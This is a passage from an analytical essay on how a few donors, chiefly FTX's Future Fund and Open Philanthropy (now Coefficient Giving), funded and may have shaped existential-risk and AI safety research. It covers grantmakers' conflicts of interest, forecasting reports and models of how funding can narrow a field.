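FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned and said that the fund might be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised, according to a summary of their letter on the website of Binance (2022), a rival exchange. According to the overview, many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them as part of the bankruptcy.

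The Future Fund lasted less than nine months. In that time organisations hired staff and planned projects around its promises, and many then had to turn to other funders, of which Open Philanthropy was by far the largest. The collapse left the field more dependent on its main donor than it had been that summer. Someone could also use it as a good natural experiment, comparing what researchers who lost FTX grants went on to study with the work of similar researchers who never had one.

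### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its own account, *The Story Behind Our New Name*. On 18 November 2025, it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said it wanted to help more funders increase their impact (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It also turned its existing programmes into cause-specific funds that several donors can join.

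Outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported, but mostly for global health. That limits how much their money could weaken one couple's hold on the field. Good Ventures was still expected to provide around $1 billion for AI in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker.

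According to the same post, Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. A longer list of donors does not guarantee more independent judgments, because several may be taking the same advice. Money also passes between funds that look separate. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022 and $5 million of a $20 million National Science Foundation programme on AI safety. Lightcone Commons, a fund launched in 2026, began with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

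Many recipients are uneasy about this dependence. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a think tank limits Good Ventures to half its budget. It must then raise $1 million elsewhere for every $1 million it accepts from Good Ventures. With a limit of one third, it must raise $2 million. Such rules protect a group's independence, but they also keep it small if other donors are scarce.

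### Paying for research and shaping it

This evidence shows that much of the field depended on very few donors, but not that the donors changed anyone's conclusions. FHI began moving towards AI years before its first major Open Philanthropy grant, and GPI published Thorstad's critique of a central argument for existential-risk research while receiving Open Philanthropy money.

The timing of grants and papers gives mixed evidence on whether funders help create research fields. The LessWrong dataset lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, yet papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. AI companies did much of this research at their own expense, and a general grant to a laboratory would not count as interpretability money. Still, a subject can evidently grow without many dedicated grants. In AI governance, however, the dataset's compiler found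 that funding came before publications, as we would expect if funders were helping to create the field.

Coefficient Giving says in a recruitment post that its grantmakers look for a gap in the field, recruit someone to start an organisation that fills it, and help that person get going. This is agenda-setting, and the funder says it has been doing more of it. It estimates that a newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It also says that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. So the number of people who decide what gets funded may be smaller than the number of donors suggests.

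A funder who chooses which questions receive money does not necessarily determine the answers. To show that funding affected conclusions, a study would have to compare researchers who worked on the same question under different funders, or compare what the same people wrote before and after their funding changed. Grant databases could supply the dates, amounts and recipients for such a study, but they don't record what the recipients found.

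### New donors in 2026

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, more than in all of 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches AI alignment.

Other funders grew even faster, so the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* imply that Coefficient Giving's share will fall from 72% to 56%. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025, and the bulletin expects around $350 million in 2026, an estimate made by doubling the total for the first half of the year. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, planned to give $100 million. The bulletin also expects about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation was becoming one of the field's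 main funders nine years after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

Staff at Anthropic could eventually give far more. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates that if each owned about 1.8% of the company, the pledges would have been worth nearly $38 billion at its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is almost four times Moskovitz's estimated fortune. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement reported by NDTV that other employees have pledged shares worth billions and that the company matches their donations. Some of this money will go to global health and politics, and some may never be donated.

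These donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of them have a direct financial interest in what AI safety researchers say. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, suggests that Anthropic's staff are likely to support groups whose work helps the company look responsible, and unlikely to support groups campaigning to halt AI development.

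Research groups differ on whether to take money from AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from the companies and their executives, and told Transformer that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. Groups that follow METR's example will have fewer potential donors, the largest of which is still Coefficient Giving.

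## People who were both theorists and grantmakers

Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried relied on other people's judgment to give away hundreds of millions of dollars, and some of those people had also written well-known arguments about existential risk or the long-term future. They could recommend money for people who worked on their questions, which is one way a few theorists could have set the field's agenda. The overlap is easy to confirm from CVs and grant pages, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone misused it.

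### Seven careers

| Person | Work on existential risk or the long-term future | Role at a funder | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | Doctoral thesis, 2013 | Open Philanthropy, 2014–2021; head of the FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Leads the Secure AI Project |
| William MacAskill | *What We Owe the Future*, 2022 | Unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Forethought |
| Holden Karnofsky | *The Most Important Century*, 2021 | Co-founded and led Open Philanthropy; left in 2024 | Anthropic |
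| Ajeya Cotra | Report on AI timelines, 2020 | Open Philanthropy from 2016, first in research and later in AI safety grants | METR |
| Joe Carlsmith | Report on power-seeking AI, 2021 | Researcher and adviser at Open Philanthropy until 2025 | Anthropic |
| Carl Shulman | Papers with Bostrom, including work on digital minds | Outside adviser to Open Philanthropy | Independent researcher |
| Andrew Snyder-Beattie | Papers on extinction and biosecurity, from 2017 | Open Philanthropy from 2019 | Runs biosecurity grants at Coefficient Giving |

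These people had very different amounts of power. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, and Beckstead recommended some of its largest existential-risk grants. A 2025 newsletter from the organisation lists Snyder-Beattie as programme director for biosecurity. Carlsmith mostly wrote research, and Shulman gave advice from outside.

They also came to grantmaking by different routes. Snyder-Beattie had been director of research at FHI. In 2017 he and Piers Millett wrote a paper on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had helped fund Millett's job at FHI, and Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy in 2019.

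Karnofsky was a funder before he was a theorist. He left a hedge fund to co-found GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised donors not to support it. By 2016 he had announced that he had changed his mind about the risks from AI, and in 2021 he published a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. The theorists influenced him, apparently by persuading him.

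### Beckstead's thesis and the grants

Beckstead is the clearest case because he worked for an institute, sat on the board of a charity, and later recommended grants to both.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most is doing what is best for the path our descendants take over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasoned that humanity may survive that long, that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if it does, and that some of the things we could do now would probably change that path by more than a minuscule amount.

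The second step needs several assumptions about value. Beckstead assumed that a good period of history makes history as a whole better, by an amount that doesn't depend on when the period occurs or what happens in other periods. The thousandth good century is then worth as much as the first. He also assumed that we should judge risky prospects by their expected value.

Beckstead acknowledged that the simplest assumptions supporting the thesis also imply "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. He had no solution, and recommended that we go on using our inconsistent principles, but "use them tastefully". He also limited the thesis to good and bad consequences, leaving other moral considerations aside.

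The acknowledgements in Beckstead's thesis show how small this circle was. MacAskill read every chapter, Bostrom gave extensive feedback on a few key ones, Shulman sent detailed written comments, and Ord helped too. But Beckstead also had to satisfy at least one philosopher who had reason to resist the thesis. He wrote it at Rutgers under Larry Temkin, and one chapter argues against Temkin's suggestion that there is a limit to how much value extra flourishing can add.

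In July 2013 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview with Beckstead about his thesis. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, later recommended AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy.

Beckstead became a research fellow at FHI and joined Open Philanthropy in 2014, according to his career summary, *About Me*. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 and 2018 he ran two smaller funds that the centre hosted for individual donors, including the Long-Term Future Fund.

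At Open Philanthropy, he investigated four large grants to FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism:

- about $2.0 million in general support for FHI, which Open Philanthropy announced in March 2017
- $2.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, also in March 2017
- a renewal of about $2.7 million for the centre
- a three-year package for FHI in July 2018, of which Open Philanthropy committed $12.3 million

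Together the grants come to more than $19 million. Beckstead could not award this money alone, because at Open Philanthropy an investigator examines and recommends a grant and other staff decide whether to approve it. The grant pages name the investigator but not the approver.

Beckstead's opinions still carried a lot of weight. When Open Philanthropy (2017) explained its first grant to FHI, it reported that he considered Bostrom a particularly original thinker and *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far. He also counted the FHI researchers' "values aligned with effective altruism" as a strength. This is direct evidence that a shared outlook helped an applicant, although foundations with a mission usually prefer people who share it.

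The case for the Centre for Effective Altruism relied even more on Beckstead's judgment. Open Philanthropy (2017) assessed whether the centre had moved money and talented people towards better projects. Beckstead thought it had, based on surveys, conversations and the assumption that when thoughtful people change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments, the change is probably for the better. Someone who doubted effective altruism would not have accepted that assumption.

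Open Philanthropy also published criticisms of both grantees. It thought FHI's junior researchers lacked guidance, Bostrom produced too much of the institute's best work, and the institute's technical expertise was limited. It found the centre's marketing too aggressive and its conferences too concerned with prestige, and it planned to provide less than half of the centre's budget. These grants do not look like favours to friends, though friends can judge each other too kindly even when their recommendations are sincere.

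### What he disclosed

The Centre for Effective Altruism disclosed a conflict of interest in *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), noting that the grant investigator was also one of its trustees. Open Philanthropy's page about the same grant, from the same month, does not mention this. Its page about the 2017 FHI grant does not mention that Beckstead used to work at FHI.

These gaps do not show that Beckstead hid anything. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* required investigators to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and took most of the old ones off its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Beckstead reported or what his colleagues did about it.

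Open Philanthropy's disclosure about its $30 million grant to OpenAI stayed public, so readers can judge that conflict of interest for themselves, which they cannot do for most of its other grants. Open Philanthropy said that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised it on technical questions, and that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works.

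By September 2019, a committee had taken over investigating grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support and Community-Building Grants (2019)*. The committee also handled a $939,263 grant for doctoral students at FHI, and Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the committee members' judgments. Using a committee made the decisions less dependent on one person.

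Beckstead had the opportunity to favour former colleagues, and he shared their outlook. To find out whether he favoured them, we would need to see how he treated equally good applications from strangers, or from people who rejected longtermism, but Open Philanthropy does not publish the applications it turns down.

### The staff of the FTX Future Fund

Beckstead left Open Philanthropy in November 2021 to run the FTX Foundation and then headed its Future Fund. The fund's team also included MacAskill, Aschenbrenner, the philosopher and legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, and later Avital Balwit. At least three of the five had written research on the long-term future.

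One of the biggest grants the fund's own staff made was about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Beckstead and colleagues. The centre was by then part of the charity Effective Ventures. Beckstead and MacAskill, who helped run the fund, were also trustees of that charity and so had a legal duty to it.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, investigated Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. *Charity Inquiry* (2024) does not name the two trustees with FTX connections, but describes one as the FTX Foundation's chief executive and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The commission found that people could not always tell whether the two were acting for the charity or for the foundation. Effective Ventures had not required new trustees to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse. But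 the commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

That finding clears the trustees of harming Effective Ventures, but receiving $14 million was unlikely to harm the charity. The critics would want to know whether the Future Fund would have chosen a different recipient if its leaders had not been on Effective Ventures' board, and the commission did not examine that.

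The Future Fund's staff checked for conflicts of interest in the grants that outside regrantors proposed, but they wrote in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* that they did not plan to publish the regrantors' names. Some effective altruists defended the secrecy because they thought applicants would otherwise flatter regrantors or tailor proposals to their tastes. One of them acknowledged that it increased the risk of nepotism. The secrecy also meant that nobody outside the fund could check whether regrantors were giving grants to their friends.

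After FTX collapsed, Beckstead worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety and then founded the Secure AI Project.

### When a funder writes the research

Open Philanthropy also employed people to write long reports on the questions that determined its spending. These reports could influence the field even without an accompanying grant.

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated when someone would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when a developer could afford that much.

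In a report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra estimated when transformative AI might arrive, based on how much computation it could take to train. One of her lowest starting points was the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32, around 10²⁴ operations. This assumes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure from an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Carlsmith, over about 10⁹ seconds. Her highest was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. These starting points are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so her answer depended heavily on how much weight each one got. She gave the most weight to estimates in between and arrived at an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

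Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divided the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build it: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build a safe version than an unsafe one that still looks attractive: 40%.
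4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying the six gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Cotra and Carlsmith have both since become more worried. In 2022 Cotra brought her date for an even chance forward to about 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Carlsmith raised his estimated probability of catastrophe to more than 10% the same year. When he left for Anthropic in 2025, he still thought AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future.

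Applicants can adopt a funder's estimates as their own assumptions even if nobody tells them to. In a hypothetical case from 2021, two researchers apply for money. The first wants to study how to control the AI systems of the 2040s. She can cite Cotra's estimate of when advanced AI will arrive and Carlsmith's estimate of how dangerous it will be, then describe her project. The second thinks advanced AI is two centuries away and wants to study how institutions decay. He has to explain why the funder's own staff are wrong before he describes his project. He might reasonably apply elsewhere or change his topic.

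In *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky relied on Cotra's work, which had relied on Carlsmith's. Someone who read all three reports might think three experts had reached similar conclusions independently, when they were colleagues using each other's figures.

Open Philanthropy also gave $38,350 to promote Ord's *The Precipice*, hoping the book would teach more people about longtermism, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Support for The Precipice*. The sum was tiny for such a funder and probably made little difference to the book's success, but the aim was to spread an idea as well as to test it.

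However, Open Philanthropy invited criticism of its own reports. It asked outside reviewers to assess Carlsmith's and published their reviews. Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, while Soares put it above 75%. In 2022 the Future Fund went further, publishing its own probabilities and offering up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed them enough, but FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes. These invitations were probably sincere, but critics still had to argue about dates and probabilities, which suited a sceptic like Thorstad better than someone who thinks such numbers are meaningless.

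The reports are also hard to portray as propaganda for AI risk. AI has advanced so quickly that Cotra's date of 2050 now looks much too late, and applicants who adopted it would have felt too little urgency.

### The same people in a small field

The innocent explanation for this overlap is quite strong. In 2014 very few people had studied existential risk for a living. A donor who wanted someone to assess work on it had to hire one of them or someone who would struggle to tell good work from bad. Most of the good candidates would have worked at FHI or had friends there.

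Universities face the same problem, because the best judge of a grant proposal is often the applicant's rival or friend. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were biased in favour of work related to their own, but were also better at judging its quality, and that this benefit slightly outweighed the harm from the bias. In an experiment at a medical school, however, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

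Academic funders deal with this partly by using several reviewers and excluding those with close ties. The US National Science Foundation usually sends a proposal to at least three outside experts. Reviewers have a conflict of interest if they sit on the applicant institution's governing board or have written a paper with the applicant in the past four years. Under rules like these, Beckstead could not have reviewed the grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism while he was its trustee. His old job at FHI would probably not have disqualified him, since he had left more than two years before.

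Open Philanthropy named its grant investigators and often published its doubts about a grantee, whereas the National Science Foundation keeps its reviewers anonymous. But a scientist rejected by one of the foundation's panels can usually apply to another funder with different reviewers. In AI safety, Open Philanthropy provided most of the philanthropic money, so a single investigator's opinion could matter much more.

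### The published rules

For years Open Philanthropy published little about how it handled conflicts of interest. The forum post *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* pointed out that the Hewlett, Carnegie and Gates foundations had put their policies online, while Open Philanthropy had published only its rule on disclosing relationships. Open Philanthropy later released a summary of the whole policy.

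Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each investigator keeps a list of relevant relationships and updates it at least once a year. The list, which stays private, covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team then recommends whether to just tell the people who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw.

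The policy now generally discourages staff from sitting on grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 version had no section on board seats.

Such a rule would have applied to a grant that divided effective altruists in 2022. Claire Zabel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, recommended giving Effective Ventures more than £10 million to buy Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Zabel was on the board of Effective Ventures. One critic, who had spent years raising money for charities, was astonished that nobody else had assessed the application. Others replied that she represented the funder on the board, much as investors do in companies, and gained nothing personally. In their view, her knowledge of the charity was the reason for having her on the board.

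Both sides have a point, but the critic's solution seems better for grants this large. Zabel could have told a colleague everything she knew about Effective Ventures and let the colleague make the recommendation, and Open Philanthropy would have kept most of the benefit of her knowledge.

These policies cover money, jobs and personal relationships. They do not require a grantmaker to disclose that she has spent years arguing for the idea an applicant wants to develop, and it is hard to see how they could. If Open Philanthropy had replaced Beckstead with someone who had never met Bostrom but found *Superintelligence* equally convincing, there would have been no conflict to disclose, and FHI would probably still have got its grant.

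## How funding can narrow a field without censorship

Philosophers and economists have studied how a funder's preference for people who share its outlook, or the prestige of a few leading scientists, can change what researchers across a field work on and believe. Their evidence comes from computer models and medicine. None of these studies measured existential-risk research, and there seems to be no comparable study of it, so they can show only what might have happened there and what to look for.

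### Heart drugs and honest researchers

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that drug companies helped change how cardiologists tested heart-rhythm drugs without having to corrupt anyone. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others checked whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Morganroth had recommended this method before he worked with the companies. The companies paid for research that used it, and the researchers who did that work published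 more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In time, even scientists with no company money adopted the method.

Holman and Bruner call the way funding can narrow a field without censorship "industrial selection". It requires researchers who use different methods, a system that rewards productive people, and a funder that can choose whom to support.

The companies also funded a cardiologist named Winkle. They cancelled his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. Holman and Bruner treat this as selection, but Winkle could reasonably have seen it as punishment, and an outsider would struggle to tell which it was.

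One simulation tested whether selection alone could mislead a field. In it, 20 researchers repeatedly choose between giving a drug and withholding it. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but researchers measure success in different ways, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. Everyone updates their beliefs rationally, using their own results and those of their contacts. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

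The company funds anyone whose methods overstate the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. Its money pays for 20 or 100 trials a round on top of the usual 50 to 100. The funding never affects anyone's judgment, but it makes the community less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and more funding reduces that likelihood further. If everyone uses the same methods, the company has no differences to select among and the effect disappears.

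Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their model. When it supported the most productive researchers, the community did even worse, because company money had made the researchers it favoured more productive. When the public funder ignored company-funded work in judging applicants, the community did better. New donors to existential-risk research could likewise worsen the effect of earlier funding if they choose people by their publication lists, or groups by their size, because they would partly be rewarding whoever got the earlier grants.

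The comparison with drug companies is partly unfair, because a company profits from methods that hide a drug's faults, whereas a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe has every reason to want the truth. If the donor's favourite methods were more accurate, selecting for them would help the field. But existential-risk researchers have nothing like the 1989 trial, so it could take them much longer to discover a mistake.

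### An invented example with two groups

A small preference can have a large effect if a funder applies it repeatedly. Suppose a field has 100 forecasters, who estimate the probability of catastrophes, and 100 historians, who study how past societies collapsed. The two groups do equally good work. One funder pays for all of them and in each round renews 90% of the forecasters' grants and 70% of the historians'. Anyone who loses a grant leaves the field.

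| Rounds | Forecasters left | Historians left | Forecasters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| 3 | 73 | 34 | 68% |
| 5 | 59 | 17 | 78% |

After five funding rounds, forecasters make up about 78% of the people left, though nobody has changed their mind. The historians would find it hard to prove unfair treatment. In the first round, 30 of them lose their grants, but so do ten forecasters, and the funders can give a plausible reason for each rejection.

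The long-run mix of approaches depends on who replaces the people who leave. If half of the recruits are always historians, the forecasters' share never rises above 75%. If recruits adopt the methods of the people still in the field, as in Holman and Bruner's model, it keeps rising towards 100%. A funder that wants to preserve a range of approaches should therefore give at least as much attention to scholarships and training programmes as to renewals.

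### Agreeing too early

A group can also settle on the wrong answer without any funder, because its members share their results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Four medical researchers compare a familiar treatment with a new one that is in fact better. Their confidence that the new one is better starts at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two above 50% try it, and both get slightly discouraging results, which would happen 16% of the time.

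If all four researchers share their results, even the most optimistic one's confidence in the new treatment falls to 46%. They all return to the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have fallen to about 56%, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. In some groups everyone saw everyone else's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings took longer but were more likely to reach the right answer. This benefit is narrower than the one Cremer and Kemp drew from the Hong–Page theorem, since it requires only that somebody keeps testing the unpopular option.

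The result depends heavily on the model's settings. Zollman gave the two treatments almost identical success rates, 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests other values. With ten researchers, each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

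Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) tested both fixed networks and networks whose links change over time. It also found that groups agreed on the wrong answer only when fully connected, and only on harder problems.

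Less communication therefore helps only when a group is small, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought other remedies were better, such as demanding more evidence before accepting a theory, or having some researchers stubbornly keep exploring the less popular one.

Existential-risk research seems to meet these conditions, since it has few researchers and very little data. But its researchers mostly exchange arguments and estimates, not the results of repeated trials. An "information cascade", which Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, is probably a closer match. For example, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag, and each announces whether they think the bag contains more red or more blue. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you all said red. The first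 person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels or outweighs your evidence, so you say red, and so does everyone after you.

Suppose people take turns privately drawing a ball from an urn and saying aloud which colour they think is more common in it. After two people say red, the third may say red whatever they drew, so the third answer adds no independent evidence. In laboratory experiments, groups wasted information in much this way, though some people helped the group by trusting their own draw. Readers could make a similar mistake if they treat agreement among the Open Philanthropy reports on AI as independent evidence, because the reports used each other's figures. Zollman warns, however, that many predictions of models of this kind remain untested.

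### The Gates Foundation and malaria

Malaria researchers argued about a dominant donor long before Cremer and Kemp's paper. According to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008), the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, compared with an average of $84 million a year in the 1990s. In February 2008, McNeil reported in the New York Times (*Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*) that Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, had complained in a memo that the foundation's dominance could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. Kochi said many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because their funding was linked, so each had an interest in protecting the others' work.

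Kochi called the consequences of the foundation's money "largely unintended", so the memo mostly describes dependence rather than threats. He was soon more direct, criticising the foundation for pressuring scientists to follow its approach, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008).

Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation rejected the "cartel" argument. A blogger noted in *Science: money = influence* (2008) that the World Health Organization (WHO) said Kochi's views were not those of the organisation as a whole. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that the dispute could be a turf war, since the foundation threatened the WHO's authority over health policy, but added that Kochi might still be right. Kochi had also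 taken a side in the scientific debate, because he wanted donors to spend more on mosquito nets and doubted that eradication was realistic.

Other people who knew the Gates Foundation were uneasy too. According to Global Policy Forum, Sally Stansfield, one of its first employees, asked "what are the controls?" if it was getting things wrong. She spoke publicly even though she was then running a World Health Organization programme that the foundation paid for. *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?*, a 2009 editorial in The Lancet, answered "a great deal, but...".

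Some grantees defended the foundation. In *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, a letter to the same journal, recipients of major malaria awards disputed an analysis of the foundation's grants by David McCoy and colleagues. They said it under-represented recipients in developing countries and ignored groups that received the money indirectly. They may well have been right, and they knew the programmes better than most people. But Kochi had complained that scientists in their position had an interest in defending each other, so their letter could not settle whether he was right.

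We have better evidence that the foundation changed the field's goals. Global-health experts had been cautious about making eradication the ultimate aim until Bill and Melinda Gates called for it in 2007. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* says their call helped start a field-wide shift. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research* says the foundation then heavily emphasized a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading malaria but would not protect vaccinated people from catching it. Such a vaccine makes sense mainly if the aim is eradication.

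This is agenda-setting by a donor, and it did not require silencing critics. It may also have been a good idea. We can't tell from the timing how much of the change was due to money, because the Gateses publicly argued for eradication while funding it.

### What happened when star scientists died

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the influence of eminent people more directly. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. They mapped 3,076 small subfields by finding papers similar to those the scientists had led in their last five years, judging similarity by titles, abstracts and keywords rather than citations or co-authorship. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

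After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total hardly changed, but the number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% for citations rose by about 38%. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions but mostly drew on newer ideas from elsewhere.

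Few of the stars had controlled funding or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that evaluated grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders' work grew more where the star had been especially distinguished. It seemed to grow less where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, though this evidence is weaker.

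A similar effect is plausible in existential-risk research, where several leading thinkers also had a say in who received grants. Beckstead and Karnofsky had far more formal power over funding than most of these life scientists. However, Azoulay and colleagues caution against applying their results to other fields, and note that gatekeeping might help a young field build on shared assumptions. The closure of FHI is a poor substitute for their experiment because it was a single event and Bostrom kept writing.

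### Telling selection from agreement

Many people who find the same argument convincing will want to work on the same problem, so a field can come to agree without funders selecting for agreement. Near-unanimity is therefore weak evidence of such selection. To tell whether funders played a part, we need to know how the agreement came about.

In the invented example, forecasters rise from 50% to 78% of the field because historians leave. Arguments could have produced the same change by persuading 56 historians to become forecasters, with all 200 researchers staying in the field. A survey taken only at the end would give the same percentages in both cases, but one that followed the same people for several years, including those who left, would show whether historians had left or become forecasters.

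| Observation | Expected from selection | Expected from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The same people's opinions over several years | They mostly stay the same | Many people change their minds |
| Departures from the field | Dissenters leave more often | Both sides leave at similar rates |
| Equally good grant applications | Those that suit the funder's views do better | The applicant's views make little difference |
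| A major funder withdraws for unrelated reasons | The mix of topics and opinions shifts | The mix changes little |
| Experts who know the arguments but don't need the money | They agree much less often than grantees | They agree about as often |

Most of these observations have another possible explanation. Someone who stops worrying about AI has a good reason to leave AI safety even if their grant is secure. Experts may have stayed out of the field because they never found its arguments convincing. And a funder's staff may sincerely think an application is better because they share its assumptions.

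Persuasion and funders' preferences have probably both affected existential-risk research. Karnofsky changed his mind about AI when he already controlled a large budget, so he had no need to please a funder. But Open Philanthropy also counted shared values as a strength when it assessed FHI. To measure the effect of such preferences, it could ask reviewers with no ties to the movement to score its old applications without knowing which had succeeded. It could then check whether applicants who disagreed with it had needed higher scores to get a grant.

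## What interviews and surveys found

Interviews and surveys can reveal what researchers believe and whose judgment they trust, which grant records and computer models cannot, but only for the people willing to answer. None of the published studies seems to have followed the same researchers for years, which would be necessary to distinguish whether the field selects people who already share its views or persuades them after they join. The studies do help show how closed the field is and how unusual its values are.

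### How ideas spread in AI safety

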